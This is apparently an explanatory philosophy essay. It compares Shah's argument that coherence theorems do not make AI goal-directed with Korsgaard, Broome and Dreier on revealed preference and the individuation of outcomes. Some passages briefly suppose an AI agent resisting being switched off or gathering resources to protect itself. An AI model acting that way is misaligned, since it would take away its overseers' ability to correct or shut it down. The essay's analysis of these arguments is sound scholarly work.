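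Adding chance does not by itself let the axioms rule out more policies, however. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits the two preferences in Allais's example. But if someone with those preferences made the two choices one after the other, Shah's function would assign a utility of 1 to each choice, because it depends on what she chose and not on how much money she got. She violates the theory only if we insist that outcomes can differ only in how much money she gets.

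The construction relies on letting utility depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. If each button had a fixed value per press, the alternating policy could never be the single best one. Always pressing the more valuable button would beat it, and if the buttons had equal value, every policy would tie. Skalse and colleagues found a similar limit in a world with two states and two actions, where there are four deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They considered the 12 strict rankings of these policies in which one particular policy comes below another. When rewards could depend only on the current state and action, they found reward functions for just six of the 12.

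So in that world, each of the four policies is best under some reward function that depends only on state and action, but no such function can produce certain rankings of all four. Someone who claimed that an agent had this kind of reward function and ranked the policies in a certain order could therefore be wrong. Shah did not assume that an AI system's utility would be limited in such ways, and he saw no reason in the theorem to assume it.

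### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. He also described an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and one that follows a randomly generated policy. None of these seems to be trying to bring anything about. Shah admitted that he had no formal definition of "goal-directed" and relied on the ordinary sense, in which a goal-directed agent acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. But each agent maximizes the utility function that we get by applying his method to its policy. There is also no particular way to exploit any of them, because a series of bad trades works only on an agent that wants something.

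One commenter objected that a twitching robot could be dangerous. If it wanted to keep twitching, it would have reason to avoid breaking down and might gather resources to protect itself. Shah replied that the robot he had in mind was a random number generator connected to motor controls. It does not calculate the value of twitching, and if it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behavior assigns utility 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

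The button game that can end shows the same difference. An agent with the policy of pressing Right at once stops playing. An agent that set out to maximize the uncorrected function for that policy would press Left, because it would gain by staying in the game. Similarly, a machine designed to collect one point per twitch might protect itself, but a machine that just twitches would not, even though "one point per twitch" is an obvious way to describe what it does.

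*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates his argument that a system's behavior can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument but claims that Shah missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and having goals.

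Whether all behavior is goal-directed depends on what "goal-directed" means. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore says that Shah's conclusion holds as long as the definition excludes some behavior. If we said that the twitching robot has the goal of twitching exactly as it does, every system would have a goal, and we couldn't predict from a system's having a goal that it would resist being switched off.

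One might also object that the robot is too stupid to matter, since the original argument was about highly intelligent systems. Shah answered that an agent could in principle know how the world will develop, and how to change it, without acting on that knowledge. For example, part of it might make excellent predictions that don't affect which action it chooses. Anyone who refuses to call such an agent intelligent is including goals in the definition of intelligence. In that case, Shah said, he would argue that we may not want to build superintelligent AI, because other systems might be as useful without the same risks.

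Shah distinguished two arguments that future AI systems will be goal-directed. The first is that we can infer this simply from knowing that a system is intelligent, and the second is that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. In the post, he disputed only the first. He wholeheartedly agreed that nobody would build an agent that knew a great deal and ignored all of it, but noted that this is an empirical fact about the people who build agents and cannot be derived from the axioms. A year later he wrote that he did think people were likely to build goal-directed agents.

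He also did not deny that goal-directed agents would maximize expected utility, and he accepted that one with a slightly wrong goal could cause a catastrophe. He expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function, one that it consults when it chooses, to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody has to write down must be fairly simple. This is plausible but not a theorem, and simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. The simplest function is the constant one, and an agent that consulted it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

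## How does describing outcomes more finely make circular preferences consistent?

Shah's function fits every policy because it can give different values to situations that differ only in what the agent did. Almost three decades earlier, John Broome had found a similar freedom in decision theory, in transitivity, the axiom that seemed safest. Transitivity forbids preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A only if the A at the start is the same outcome as the A at the end, so we have to decide whether it is before we can apply the axiom. Philosophers call deciding which differences make two outcomes distinct the individuation of outcomes.

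### Maurice's three preferences

In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome because visiting cities bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, so his preferences are circular.

Maurice's explanation is that he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, and he doesn't like being a coward. He sees nothing cowardly in choosing Rome over the mountains, since going to Rome is cultured. Cowardice therefore matters in only one of the three comparisons.

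If we take the explanation seriously, "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Maurice can stay at home having refused Rome, or stay at home having refused the mountains, and he likes the first much better than the second. We can now list four outcomes from best to worst:

1. home, having refused Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having refused the mountains

Each of his three preferences is for one outcome on the list over the one just below it. We could assign the outcomes the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Maurice would always prefer the outcome with the higher number. He would make the same choices as before, but his preferences would no longer be circular.

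### Cases where the finer description looks right

People's reasons for choosing an option often depend on what else is on offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes Sen's best-known example, which concerns a fruit basket at a dinner table. When the basket holds one apple, a guest politely takes nothing. When it holds two, she takes one. She chose nothing over an apple in the first case and that same apple over nothing in the second, which violates the standard conditions for consistent choice. But her behavior is reasonable, and it becomes consistent once we distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. She ranks taking one of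 two apples first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third.

A decision theory course's *Homework 2* (2019) credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with a version in which the preferences form a full circle. A diner chooses between two pieces of fruit, and his companion gets the other. He takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but if the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. The reason for splitting "large apple" into two outcomes is even stronger here than in Maurice's case, because the companion actually gets a different fruit in each.

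A person can also learn something from what else is on offer. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing tea in a house presumed to be free of cocaine from tea in a house where people use it. The guest ranks the first above staying at home and the second below it. She learns from the offer of cocaine which kind of tea she would get, but her ranking stays the same.

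Bossert and Suzumura propose another way to handle the last apple, without redescribing the outcomes. They list the options that a norm forbids on each occasion and ask only whether the person chose the best of the permitted ones. The guest who leaves the last apple passes this test because the norm forbids taking it. But their theory puts almost no limit on the list. An observer could list everything a person did not choose as forbidden, and then everyone would pass. Bossert and Suzumura say that they do not recommend arbitrary norms, but preferring "don't take the last apple" to a list made up to fit the choices requires a judgment about manners.

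### The same step for any circle

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor named Herb whose circular preferences have no sensible explanation. Herb wants only a higher return on his investment. He likes the idea of buying Fiat shares rather than Renault, but hates the idea of buying Volkswagen rather than Renault, or Fiat rather than Volkswagen. These feelings have no connection to how the shares will perform. Yet we can make his preferences consistent in the same way as Maurice's, by describing the outcomes more finely.

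| | Maurice | Herb |
|---|---|---|
| First preference | Home over Rome | Fiat over Renault |
| Second preference | Rome over mountaineering | Renault over Volkswagen |
| Third preference | Mountaineering over home | Volkswagen over Fiat |
| Best outcome after the split | Home, having refused Rome | Fiat when the alternative is Renault |
| Worst outcome after the split | Home, having refused the mountains | Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen |

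The same method works for any circle of preferences, whether or not it involves cowardice or shares. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". We then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, with B above C in between. Splitting one option is also enough for a longer circle.

If someone's preferences form many overlapping circles, we can split each option into separate outcomes, one for each alternative it is compared with. Ten options make 45 pairs, so this gives 90 outcomes, each of which appears in only one comparison. We then assign 1 to the preferred outcome in each pair and 0 to the other, or the same number to both if the person is indifferent. These numbers are much the same as the ones and zeros in Shah's function, and they fit any pattern of preferences between pairs.

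Describing outcomes more finely can also remove violations of other axioms. In Allais's example, people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utilities for sums of money fit both preferences. They can fit, though, if regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 worse than just getting nothing. We can set ordinary nothing at 0, $2,400 at 1, $2,500 at 1.1 and nothing with regret at −3. The gamble is then worth 0.363 + 0.66 − 0.03 = 0.993, less than the 1 for the certain $2,400. In the other choice, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 0.363, more than the 0.34 for the 34% chance of $2,400. Regret is a believable reason, as cowardice was for Maurice, but the arithmetic would work just as well with an invented one.

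### Broome's dilemma for the moderate Humean

Broome argued that moderate Humeans, who criticize only combinations of preferences, cannot maintain their position, because they have to decide what to do about people like Herb.

If a moderate Humean counts any difference as enough to make two outcomes distinct, Maurice has transitive preferences, but so do Herb and everyone else whose choices seem circular. The Humean wanted transitivity to rule out some combinations of preferences, and it no longer rules out any that a person could act on. Filipović points out that this is a serious loss for the Humean, who thinks practical rationality is only consistency. If the requirements of consistency are empty, she has no others.

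She could instead reject Herb's split. She could allow that Fiat beside Renault and Fiat beside Volkswagen are two outcomes, but insist that Herb be indifferent between them. She would then be calling a particular preference irrational, however well it fits with the rest of his preferences, which Humeans say nobody can do. Or she could insist that the two are one outcome. Broome thought this is essentially the same, since he held that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If he is right, she can count them as one only by assuming that nobody could rationally prefer one to the other.

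It would also be strange for a Humean to object to Herb's preferring Fiat beside Renault to Fiat beside Volkswagen, since Hume held that reason cannot condemn even someone who would sooner see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched.

Even if the Humean counts two outcomes as distinct only when Herb cares about the difference, Herb's outcomes are still distinct, because he does care. Filipović argues that this is bound to happen, because a person's interests determine both what the outcomes are and how they rank. Anyone who puts the same option in two places in her ranking usually has some reason for doing so, and that reason is enough to split the option in two.

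A more promising reply appeals to Herb's own aim. The critic can argue that Herb wants only a higher return, and that Fiat shares earn the same return whatever else is on offer, so by his own standard he should be indifferent between the two ways of buying them. Because the standard is Herb's, the critic doesn't have to say which preferences are rational in themselves. But Herb also has strong feelings about which shares are offered together, and he acts on them. The critic therefore has to show that Herb is after the return and that his feelings get in the way of it, when one could equally say that he wants both to earn a good return and to avoid pairings he hates.

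Broome concluded that rationality restricts individual preferences. It may require Herb to be indifferent between his two Fiats while allowing Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, if refusing the mountains really is cowardly. Other philosophers have proposed rules meant to avoid the dilemma while keeping more of Hume's view.

### What a series of choices can show

Perhaps we could settle whether Maurice's preferences are circular by watching him for long enough. James Dreier saw an obstacle to this, although he said in *Rational preference* (1996) that he hoped decision theory could account for much of practical rationality, because he found the Humean view very attractive.

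The obstacle is that Maurice can never choose between some of the outcomes on his list. He prefers staying home after refusing Rome over going to Rome, and Rome over mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying home after refusing Rome over mountaineering. But if somebody offers him mountaineering and he stays home, he has refused mountaineering, not Rome. Filipović explains that Dreier called preferences of this kind non-practical. Maurice can have them only by imagining a situation and asking himself what he would like better.

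Four outcomes make six pairs. If Maurice is only ever offered two options at a time, he can face a real choice in three of those pairs, which match his three original preferences: home or Rome, Rome or mountaineering, and mountaineering or home. Transitivity then determines what he must prefer in the other three pairs, but he can never choose between the outcomes in any of them. So after the split, transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences, but he can't violate it by anything he does.

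An observer who refuses to split the outcomes, and treats staying at home as the same outcome whatever the alternative, still has to observe the three choices one after another. Suppose Maurice stays at home instead of going to Rome one weekend, goes to Rome instead of the mountains the next, and goes to the mountains instead of staying at home on the third. The observer can say that his preferences are circular, or that he had changed his mind by the third weekend. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* attributes part of the emptiness of the requirement to this dependence on time. People's tastes change as they learn, and an earlier choice can affect a later one, so a charitable observer can nearly always find a change of taste that removes the circle.

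The observer could try to get around this by asking Maurice to decide everything at once. She gives him a form listing the three pairs, asks him to tick one option in each, and promises to hold him to his answers. He can fill in the form in eight ways, two of which are circular. But if he hands in a circular one, he has made a single choice from eight possible forms, and this fits any ranking that puts that form first.

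She would do better to repeat the offers many times in random order. If Maurice made the same circular choices thirty times, changing tastes could explain them only if his tastes had shifted back and forth in step with her offers, which nobody would believe. The evidence would show that his choice depends on the alternative. He could have either circular preferences among three outcomes or transitive preferences among four, and both explanations predict the same choice on every occasion. So no sequence of choices can show that his preferences are circular, even a sequence of trades that leaves him poorer.

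### Could the circle be in his mind?

Whether it makes sense to ask which explanation is true depends on what a preference is. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, calls preference a slippery notion and, to make progress, adopts the economists' idea that it is a disposition to choose. This definition covers the three preferences among Maurice's four outcomes that he can act on. It gives no clear answer about the other three, because he can never face those choices.

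Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers take preferences to be mental states that cannot be reduced to choices. On this view, Maurice can have all three of his preferences at once, even when nobody is offering him a trip, so the fact that he can act on only one at a time does not make them consistent. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of the same book on the structure of the self, relies on a similar contrast between choices, which happen at particular times, and the concepts behind the preferences they express, which do not.

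If preferences are mental states, two people who always choose alike can differ in whether their preferences are consistent. Suppose Maurice has a brother, Boris, who would always make the same choices. Boris has never thought about cowardice. He considers each offer separately and has not noticed that his preferences form a circle. He says that staying at home is the same to him whether he turned down Rome or mountaineering. If that is true, a utility function must give both ways of staying at home the same number. That number would have to be higher than Rome's and lower than mountaineering's, but Rome's must be higher than mountaineering's. No utility function can do this, so Boris's preferences are inconsistent even though he chooses exactly as Maurice does.

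To find this out, we had to ask Boris about a choice he will never face. His answer is not conclusive either, because he may mind looking like a coward and be too embarrassed to say so. In that case he does mind something, and the observer who believed him was wrong about it.

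## Is Korsgaard's argument the same as the argument about utility functions?

An observer who saw only their choices could not tell Maurice from Boris, although only Boris's preferences are circular. Korsgaard's instrumentalist has the same difficulty with the student who neglects her exam. He takes her end to be whatever she pursued that week, so he can never find that she failed to pursue it. If we use Shah's method to construct a utility function from the same week, she will have maximized it whatever she did.

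### What the two arguments share

Hubin drew much of this comparison in print in 2001, seventeen years before Shah's post. He wrote that Hume, as Korsgaard interprets him, holds "what amounts to a revealed-preference theory," and that nobody can fail to maximize expected utility if preferences are just choices. He was not writing about AI, so the comparison with Shah has to be put together from the two literatures. The steps correspond closely:

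| | Korsgaard's instrumentalist | An observer using Shah's method |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standard applies | The person's own ends | The agent's own utility function |
| How we find the standard | Her end is whatever her conduct shows she wanted most | The function gives 1 to each action the policy takes and 0 to the others |
| What falling short would be | Knowingly not taking the means to her end | Choosing an option with less expected utility |
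| Who falls short | Nobody | No policy |
| What goes missing | A requirement that could guide her | A prediction that could turn out wrong |
| What its author would add | Ends that reason requires her to have | Facts about the people who build AI systems |

Hubin's example of a spa shows how much behavior this kind of reasoning can excuse. Decision theorists often say that circular preferences are irrational because a trader who has them would pay for a series of trades that left her where she started, only poorer. Hubin imagines Arnold at a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. His payments follow the same pattern as the trader's, but nobody thinks he is irrational, since he wanted some time in each room. If we infer preferences from behavior alone, we have to suppose that the trader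 wanted to own each of her goods for a while, just as an instrumentalist has to suppose that Howard wanted to avoid needles more than he wanted to live.

But the instrumentalist, unlike Shah, has to hold that a person's conduct reveals her end, the standard for judging whether she acts rationally. Shah proved only that for every policy there is some function that fits it, not that the function measures anything the agent cares about. To conclude from Shah's result that nobody can fail by her own standard, we would have to add that the function that fits a person's conduct is her standard.

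In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that a representation theorem shows only that we can describe someone as maximizing expected utility, not that the person has the beliefs and values in the description. They point out that we can also describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until his beliefs and values suddenly become those of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences between options stay the same. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, although he no longer acts on what he believes and values.

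One could reply that Holmes's utilities have not changed, because utility is only a way of writing down how someone ranks the options. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, calls this the formalist interpretation. He contrasts it with a realist interpretation, on which the strength of a preference is a psychological fact. The formalist reply is consistent, but a formalist who relies on it can no longer use Holmes's utilities to explain his choices or to judge whether he is doing well by his own values.

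### Requiring something and predicting something

Cullity and Gaut (1997), in their *Introduction* to the volume where Korsgaard's essay first appeared, distinguish "Why should I do that?", which asks for a justification, from "Why did she do that?", which asks for an explanation. What explains an action often does not justify it. Korsgaard's argument is about justification, since she asks how the instrumental principle could guide anyone. Shah wanted to know what we can expect an AI system to do, which is closer to explanation.

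A requirement can apply to someone even if it does not help us predict what she will do. Suppose the student has sincerely intended to pass since September but never follows through on anything. The means-end requirement applies to her and she violates it, but knowing her intention would not help us predict how she will spend the week.

We can also predict the behavior of someone to whom no requirement applies. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person disposed to turn on any radio that she sees is off. Anyone who knew this could predict what she would do, but Quinn could not see how the disposition gave her even a slight reason to do it. Hubin agreed, and pointed out that someone may be prone to fall asleep at department meetings without valuing it at all. Quinn meant the example as a problem for Humeans, but Hubin replied that no Humean he knew of thought that valuing something was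 only a disposition to act.

A premise that repairs one argument may therefore not repair the other. If reason required the student to care about her education, as a Kantian might hold, we could criticize her for neglecting it, but we couldn't reliably predict that she would pursue it, because people often fall short of what reason requires. And if we know that engineers trained a program to win at chess, we can predict many of its moves without thinking that it ought to win.

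Even so, conduct alone supports neither the requirement nor the prediction, and for the same reason. Hubin argued that revealed preference theory is as useless for prediction as for criticism, because behavior alone never shows which features of a situation mattered. If the student goes out on a sunny Monday, she may be avoiding her notes, enjoying the sun or keeping her Mondays free. Monday's behavior fits all of these explanations, but they lead to different forecasts for a rainy Tuesday.

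Buchak (2009) reviews *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who thought the two failures could not be separated. He said decision theory has three jobs: guiding people's decisions, assessing them, and explaining or predicting them. He argued that a version of the theory can do one of these jobs only if it can do the others. If he was right, a utility function that predicts nothing could not guide anyone either, and Korsgaard's and Shah's complaints would amount to the same thing.

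Buchak was not convinced. A person who is deciding may have to regard her choice as still open, while someone predicting her has to assume something about how she will choose. So a theory might help her decide without helping anyone else predict her decision. The well-intentioned student seems to support this. She could work out from her own values that she should study, and her friends would still be right to expect that she won't.

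### Ends that change and functions that don't

Korsgaard's instrumentalist explains away failures by saying that the person's end has changed. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay shows why this is often a good excuse. Suppose I want something on Monday that I can get only by doing something on Thursday, and by Thursday I no longer want it. It would be unreasonable to expect me to take the means on Thursday, because I can be required to take the means only to ends I still have.

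With a utility function over histories, this excuse is unnecessary. Suppose the student studies on Monday and goes out on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The corrected version of Shah's function gives a point for each day that follows the policy and nothing after the first departure from it, so her four days are worth 4, and studying on all four would be worth 1. The function is the same on Thursday as on Monday. From the start, it gives a point for studying on Monday and a point for stopping on Tuesday, so nothing in it corresponds to a change of mind.

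We can translate any change of end into an unchanging function in this way, but some facts get lost. Imagine three students who all study on Monday and then stop:

- Carla only ever wanted a look at the material.
- Dina meant to pass but gave up on Tuesday.
- Erin meant to pass all week and went out anyway.

Carla, Dina and Erin get the same utility function. But only Erin has violated the means-end requirement, because Carla never had the end and Dina dropped it. In ordinary life we would look for further signs, such as whether Dina told her study partner she was quitting, or whether Erin kept promising herself she would start the next day.

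The difference also affects what would let us recognize a failure. Suppose an instrumentalist accepted that people have only simple ends, such as passing an exam or having a free week, and that these last for at least a week. Then a student who studied on Monday and stopped must have failed at something. The instrumentalist could avoid this result by saying that her end was to study on Monday only, but that is not a simple end. Requiring a utility function over histories to stay the same for a week would not reveal a failure, because such a function never changes anyway.

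Decision theorists who let preferences change run into a problem much like Korsgaard's. In her review, Buchak discusses one strategy, resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even if one's preferences have changed. Suppose that on Sunday the student resolves to study every evening, and that by Tuesday she would rather go out. If on Tuesday she also prefers to keep her resolutions, she is simply acting on her present preferences. If she has no such preference, it is hard to see what could move her to study.

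She could instead plan around the change, for example by arranging on Sunday to study with a friend who won't let her leave. This may work, but she is then treating her future self as an obstacle rather than as someone bound by Sunday's decision. Korsgaard thought that willing an end involves a commitment that should still count on Tuesday. A utility function over whole histories cannot represent the student's conflict, because it doesn't include separate preferences for Sunday and Tuesday.

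### Violations that leave no trace

Even if no behavior could show that someone has violated a requirement, people may still be able to violate it, just as a burglar who leaves no evidence has still broken the law. Dreier claimed only that the choices a person is able to make could not show us that she has circular preferences. To conclude that she cannot have them, we would also need the premise that preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose.

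Erin's case shows the difference for the means-end requirement. She violates the requirement, but her behavior doesn't show it because she behaves the same way as Dina. It would be possible to violate the requirement even if nobody had ever been in Erin's position. Cullity and Gaut make this point against Hume, arguing that it would plainly be irrational to want an end but not what one reasonably believes to be the best means to it, whether or not anyone has ever done so.

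Hubin uses the example of a woman named Amelia to show that a person's conduct, pursuits and ends may not match. When Amelia talks to her overbearing mother, she regularly says things that start a quarrel. She chooses her words freely, but she does not want the quarrels and is not trying to start them, so an observer who inferred her ends from her conduct would get them wrong. Later, Amelia works hard to keep the peace because she believes this will lead to a healthier relationship, which is what she most wants. But only standing up to her mother would achieve that, so her pursuit does not serve her end.

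Amelia's peacekeeping only partly answers Korsgaard, because it rests on a false belief, and Korsgaard was looking for a fault in someone who had the facts right. The quarrels may come closer to an answer, if Amelia knows what her remarks will do and makes them anyway. Most people can remember doing something similar.

Meacham and Weisberg think that people routinely fail to maximize expected utility. Some people drive three extra miles to save ten cents a gallon on gasoline, although the additional fuel costs more than they save. Many would cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. People with weak wills give in to temptation even though they know it is against their interests.

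A defender of expected utility can accommodate all of this by supposing, for instance, that the drivers take great pleasure in a bargain. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if we count every impulse and habit as part of a person's utility, then utility is whatever remains of her preferences after we subtract her beliefs. It no longer represents what she values, and the claim that she maximizes it becomes trivial. The student's reluctance to open her notes would then count toward her utility just as her wish to pass does, and if she went out, we would have to say that going out was worth more to her.

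The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested a less drastic way to keep the theory. A dieter who eats a treat prefers eating it, but would also prefer not to have that preference. The student might prefer to go out and wish she didn't have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that, on this account, she has still done nothing wrong. She maximized expected utility, and she cannot change her preferences at will, so the better outcome merely failed to happen to her. This objection is very close to Korsgaard's complaint about Howard.

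We might try to identify the student's real preferences by counting only those she both states and acts on. Buchak reports an objection to this. The student says she wants to pass but acts as if she doesn't, so she would first have to decide which preference to endorse. To decide that, she would need a preference of the right kind about her preferences, and it could raise the same question.

A machine can also fail in a way that doesn't show in its behavior. Suppose a program stores Ana's utilities and correctly calculates that studying is the better option, but a fault in another component makes it select the other option. Its behavior maximizes some utility function, but not the one it stores. An engineer could find the fault by reading the code. Korsgaard would presumably not call the program irrational, because it has no will, but it falls short of a standard that we can identify without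 looking at its output.

### Advice that nobody can use

Dreier thought it misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximize expected utility, because a person whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and a person whose preferences obey them is already maximizing one. He preferred to tell people to attend to the axioms, which is advice a person can fail to follow. He also warned that talk of maximizing suggests a quantity that exists before anyone has constructed the utility function.

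Some quantities exist in that way, and advice to maximize them has content. Wedgwood considers what would happen if "preferring" A to B meant expecting more money from A. Preferences would then automatically be transitive, and people could choose against them. But the rule that we should choose what we prefer would be absurd. Under that rule, it would be irrational to buy insurance for more than its expected payout, and insurers must charge more than that to stay in business.

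A famous gamble shows how bad a rule of maximizing expected money would be. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected payment (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ...), so the expected payment has no limit, and under the rule it would be irrational to refuse a ticket at any price. People can fall short of a standard that is fixed independently of their choices, but then we have to show that it is the right standard. Korsgaard likewise has to show that her required ends are the right ones.

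Dreier's advice does not cover every kind of failure either. Wedgwood separates the claim that a rational person's preferences maximize expected utility from the principle that a rational person never chooses an option when she believes that one she prefers is available. Ana's preferences obey the axioms, but she breaks this principle when she goes out. Boris breaks the axioms, though each of his choices between two options matches his preference. Korsgaard's argument mainly concerns the connection between what a person wants and what she does, while Broome's and Shah's arguments concern the pattern of preferences. If we define preferences as choices, the connection holds by definition, and if we also describe outcomes finely enough, so do the axioms.

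How we judge the student therefore depends on what we take her week to show:

| What we suppose about the student | Does she fail by her own standard? |
|---|---|
| Her end is whatever she pursued | No, and nothing else she might have done would have been a failure |
| Her utility function is the one that fits her policy | No, and neither would any other policy |
| Her utilities include every impulse that moved her | No, because going out must have been worth more to her |
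| She gave up the exam on Tuesday | No, because she dropped the end |
| She intended to pass all week and knew that she had to study | Yes, she violated the means-end requirement |
| She judged studying to be the better option, as Ana did | Yes, although her preferences obey the axioms |

Korsgaard's argument and Shah's are the same on the first two suppositions, where conduct alone determines what the student is after. They differ on what a better supposition would require. Suppose we learned that all week she really had intended to pass. Korsgaard thought that a Humean who relies on what people "really want" must also show that they ought to pursue it when something else tempts them, and that this goes beyond instrumental reason. Hubin replied that Humeans, who think reasons come from what a person values, have always claimed that people ought to pursue what they really want. He accepted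 that this claim is not itself a principle about means.

We don't need to settle that dispute to predict what the student will do. We only need to know whether her intention controls what she does, not whether it has any authority over her. Her intention did not control what she did. Similarly, even if we found a goal stored inside an AI system, we would still have to find out whether the goal determines how the system acts.

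## Which rules have been proposed to make inconsistency possible again?

The student can fail by her own standard only if something other than her conduct determines that standard. Circular preferences raise the same problem. If an observer may treat one option as two different outcomes whenever doing so removes a circle, nobody is ever inconsistent, so philosophers have looked for a rule about when observers may do this.

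Ideally, such a rule would classify Maurice as consistent and Herb as inconsistent. Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly only when he could have gone mountaineering. Herb wants a higher return on his investment, but he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Some proposed rules appeal to standards for what is worth caring about, others appeal to facts about what the person does care about, and a few limit what an interpreter may suppose the person cares about.

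### Differences that justify a preference

An undemanding rule would let an observer split an outcome only if the two parts really differ, not if he has described the same thing twice. Bermúdez considered an invariance principle of this kind, which Buchak explains using a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise saving nobody, people tended to save the 200. Given a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance of no deaths, otherwise 600 deaths, they tended to gamble. Both choices offer the same options, so under the invariance principle these people are inconsistent, however much they value a life.

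But Herb passes this test, because buying a Fiat after turning down a Renault is a different course of events from buying a Fiat after turning down a Volkswagen, even if the difference is trivial.

Broome therefore wanted a rule about which differences matter, and stated it in two ways. His principle of individuation is that we should count two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His requirement of indifference is that we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires a person to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way.

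Suppose nothing about the pairings makes it rational to prefer one Fiat purchase to the other. Under the principle of individuation, Herb has three outcomes and prefers them in a circle. Under the requirement of indifference, he has four, but he must be indifferent between the two Fiats. If he is, his choices violate transitivity, and if he is not, he violates the requirement. Broome thought the two rules amount to the same condition because both depend on what he called justifiers, differences that make a preference rational. Under either rule, we have to decide whether a given difference is a justifier.

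Baccelli and Mongin (2021) point out in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that the words "makes it rational" are ambiguous. On what they call the thin notion of rationality, we take a person's desires as given and ask only whether her preferences fit them. On the thick notion, we also ask whether the desires are appropriate, for instance whether a guest who politely leaves the larger piece of cake was right to be polite on that occasion. Herb's hatred of certain pairings is a justifier in the thin sense, so he is irrational only on the thick notion. Broome needs the thick notion, since he counts something as a justifier only if it affects how good an outcome is. On his view, Maurice has a justifier if refusing the mountains really is cowardly.

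The two rules do differ over what is at fault. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, considers someone who prefers x to y and pays to get x, although rationality requires her to be indifferent. Under Broome's principle of individuation, or a similar one that Johan Gustafsson proposed in 2022, her utility function cannot distinguish x from y, so she fails to maximize expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she does exactly what she should given her desire, and the desire is irrational. The requirement of indifference fits his diagnosis better because it makes the preference itself irrational. As Broome argued, though, a moderate Humean can accept neither rule.

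It can also be hard to tell what counts as a justifier. Filipović develops a difficulty that Bermúdez raised, and changes Maurice's story to do so. Maurice now expects that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down a trip to the mountains, but not after turning down Rome. Filipović suspects that Broome would not count this feeling as a justifier, but is unsure. If it does count, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings should not, unless Broome has a list of rationally allowed feelings. If it does not count, Maurice may reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

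Bermúdez objects that Broome's rule presupposes the theory it was meant to complete. To use the theory to assess a person's preferences, we first have to know what her outcomes are, and to know that, we have to know which preferences it is rational for her to have. Buchak suggests in reply that someone who sets up a decision badly may have made a mistake other than being irrational in the decision theorist's sense. That would end the circularity, but we would still need a standard for a bad setup.

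### Preferences that nobody could act on

To avoid judging what Maurice cares about, Dreier proposed asking him about choices he can never face, such as whether he prefers staying at home after refusing Rome to going mountaineering. If the answers fit into a single ranking with his ordinary preferences, his preferences are transitive. Someone in Maurice's position who had not noticed the circle in his preferences, or did not care which alternative he had refused, would be irrational. In a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, Dreier argues that an observer may be able to rationalize an agent's preferences by inventing an unusual desire, but that if the agent has no such desire, "it might be a real violation."

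Boris therefore fails the test because he is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. Reaching this result doesn't require anyone to decide whether cowardice matters.

Herb may pass it, however. For his ranking to be transitive, he must prefer:

- Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen
- Fiat beside Renault to Fiat beside Volkswagen
- Renault to Fiat beside Volkswagen

Given how Herb feels about the pairings, Filipović finds it plausible that Herb has all three preferences. But Filipović objects that they do nothing to explain why Herb's choices are rational, and that we could add suitable hypothetical preferences to any circle. Dreier's test, however, clears someone only if we find that he has these preferences, not merely that he could have them. Filipović has shown that the test clears some people whom we would like to criticize, but not that everyone passes.

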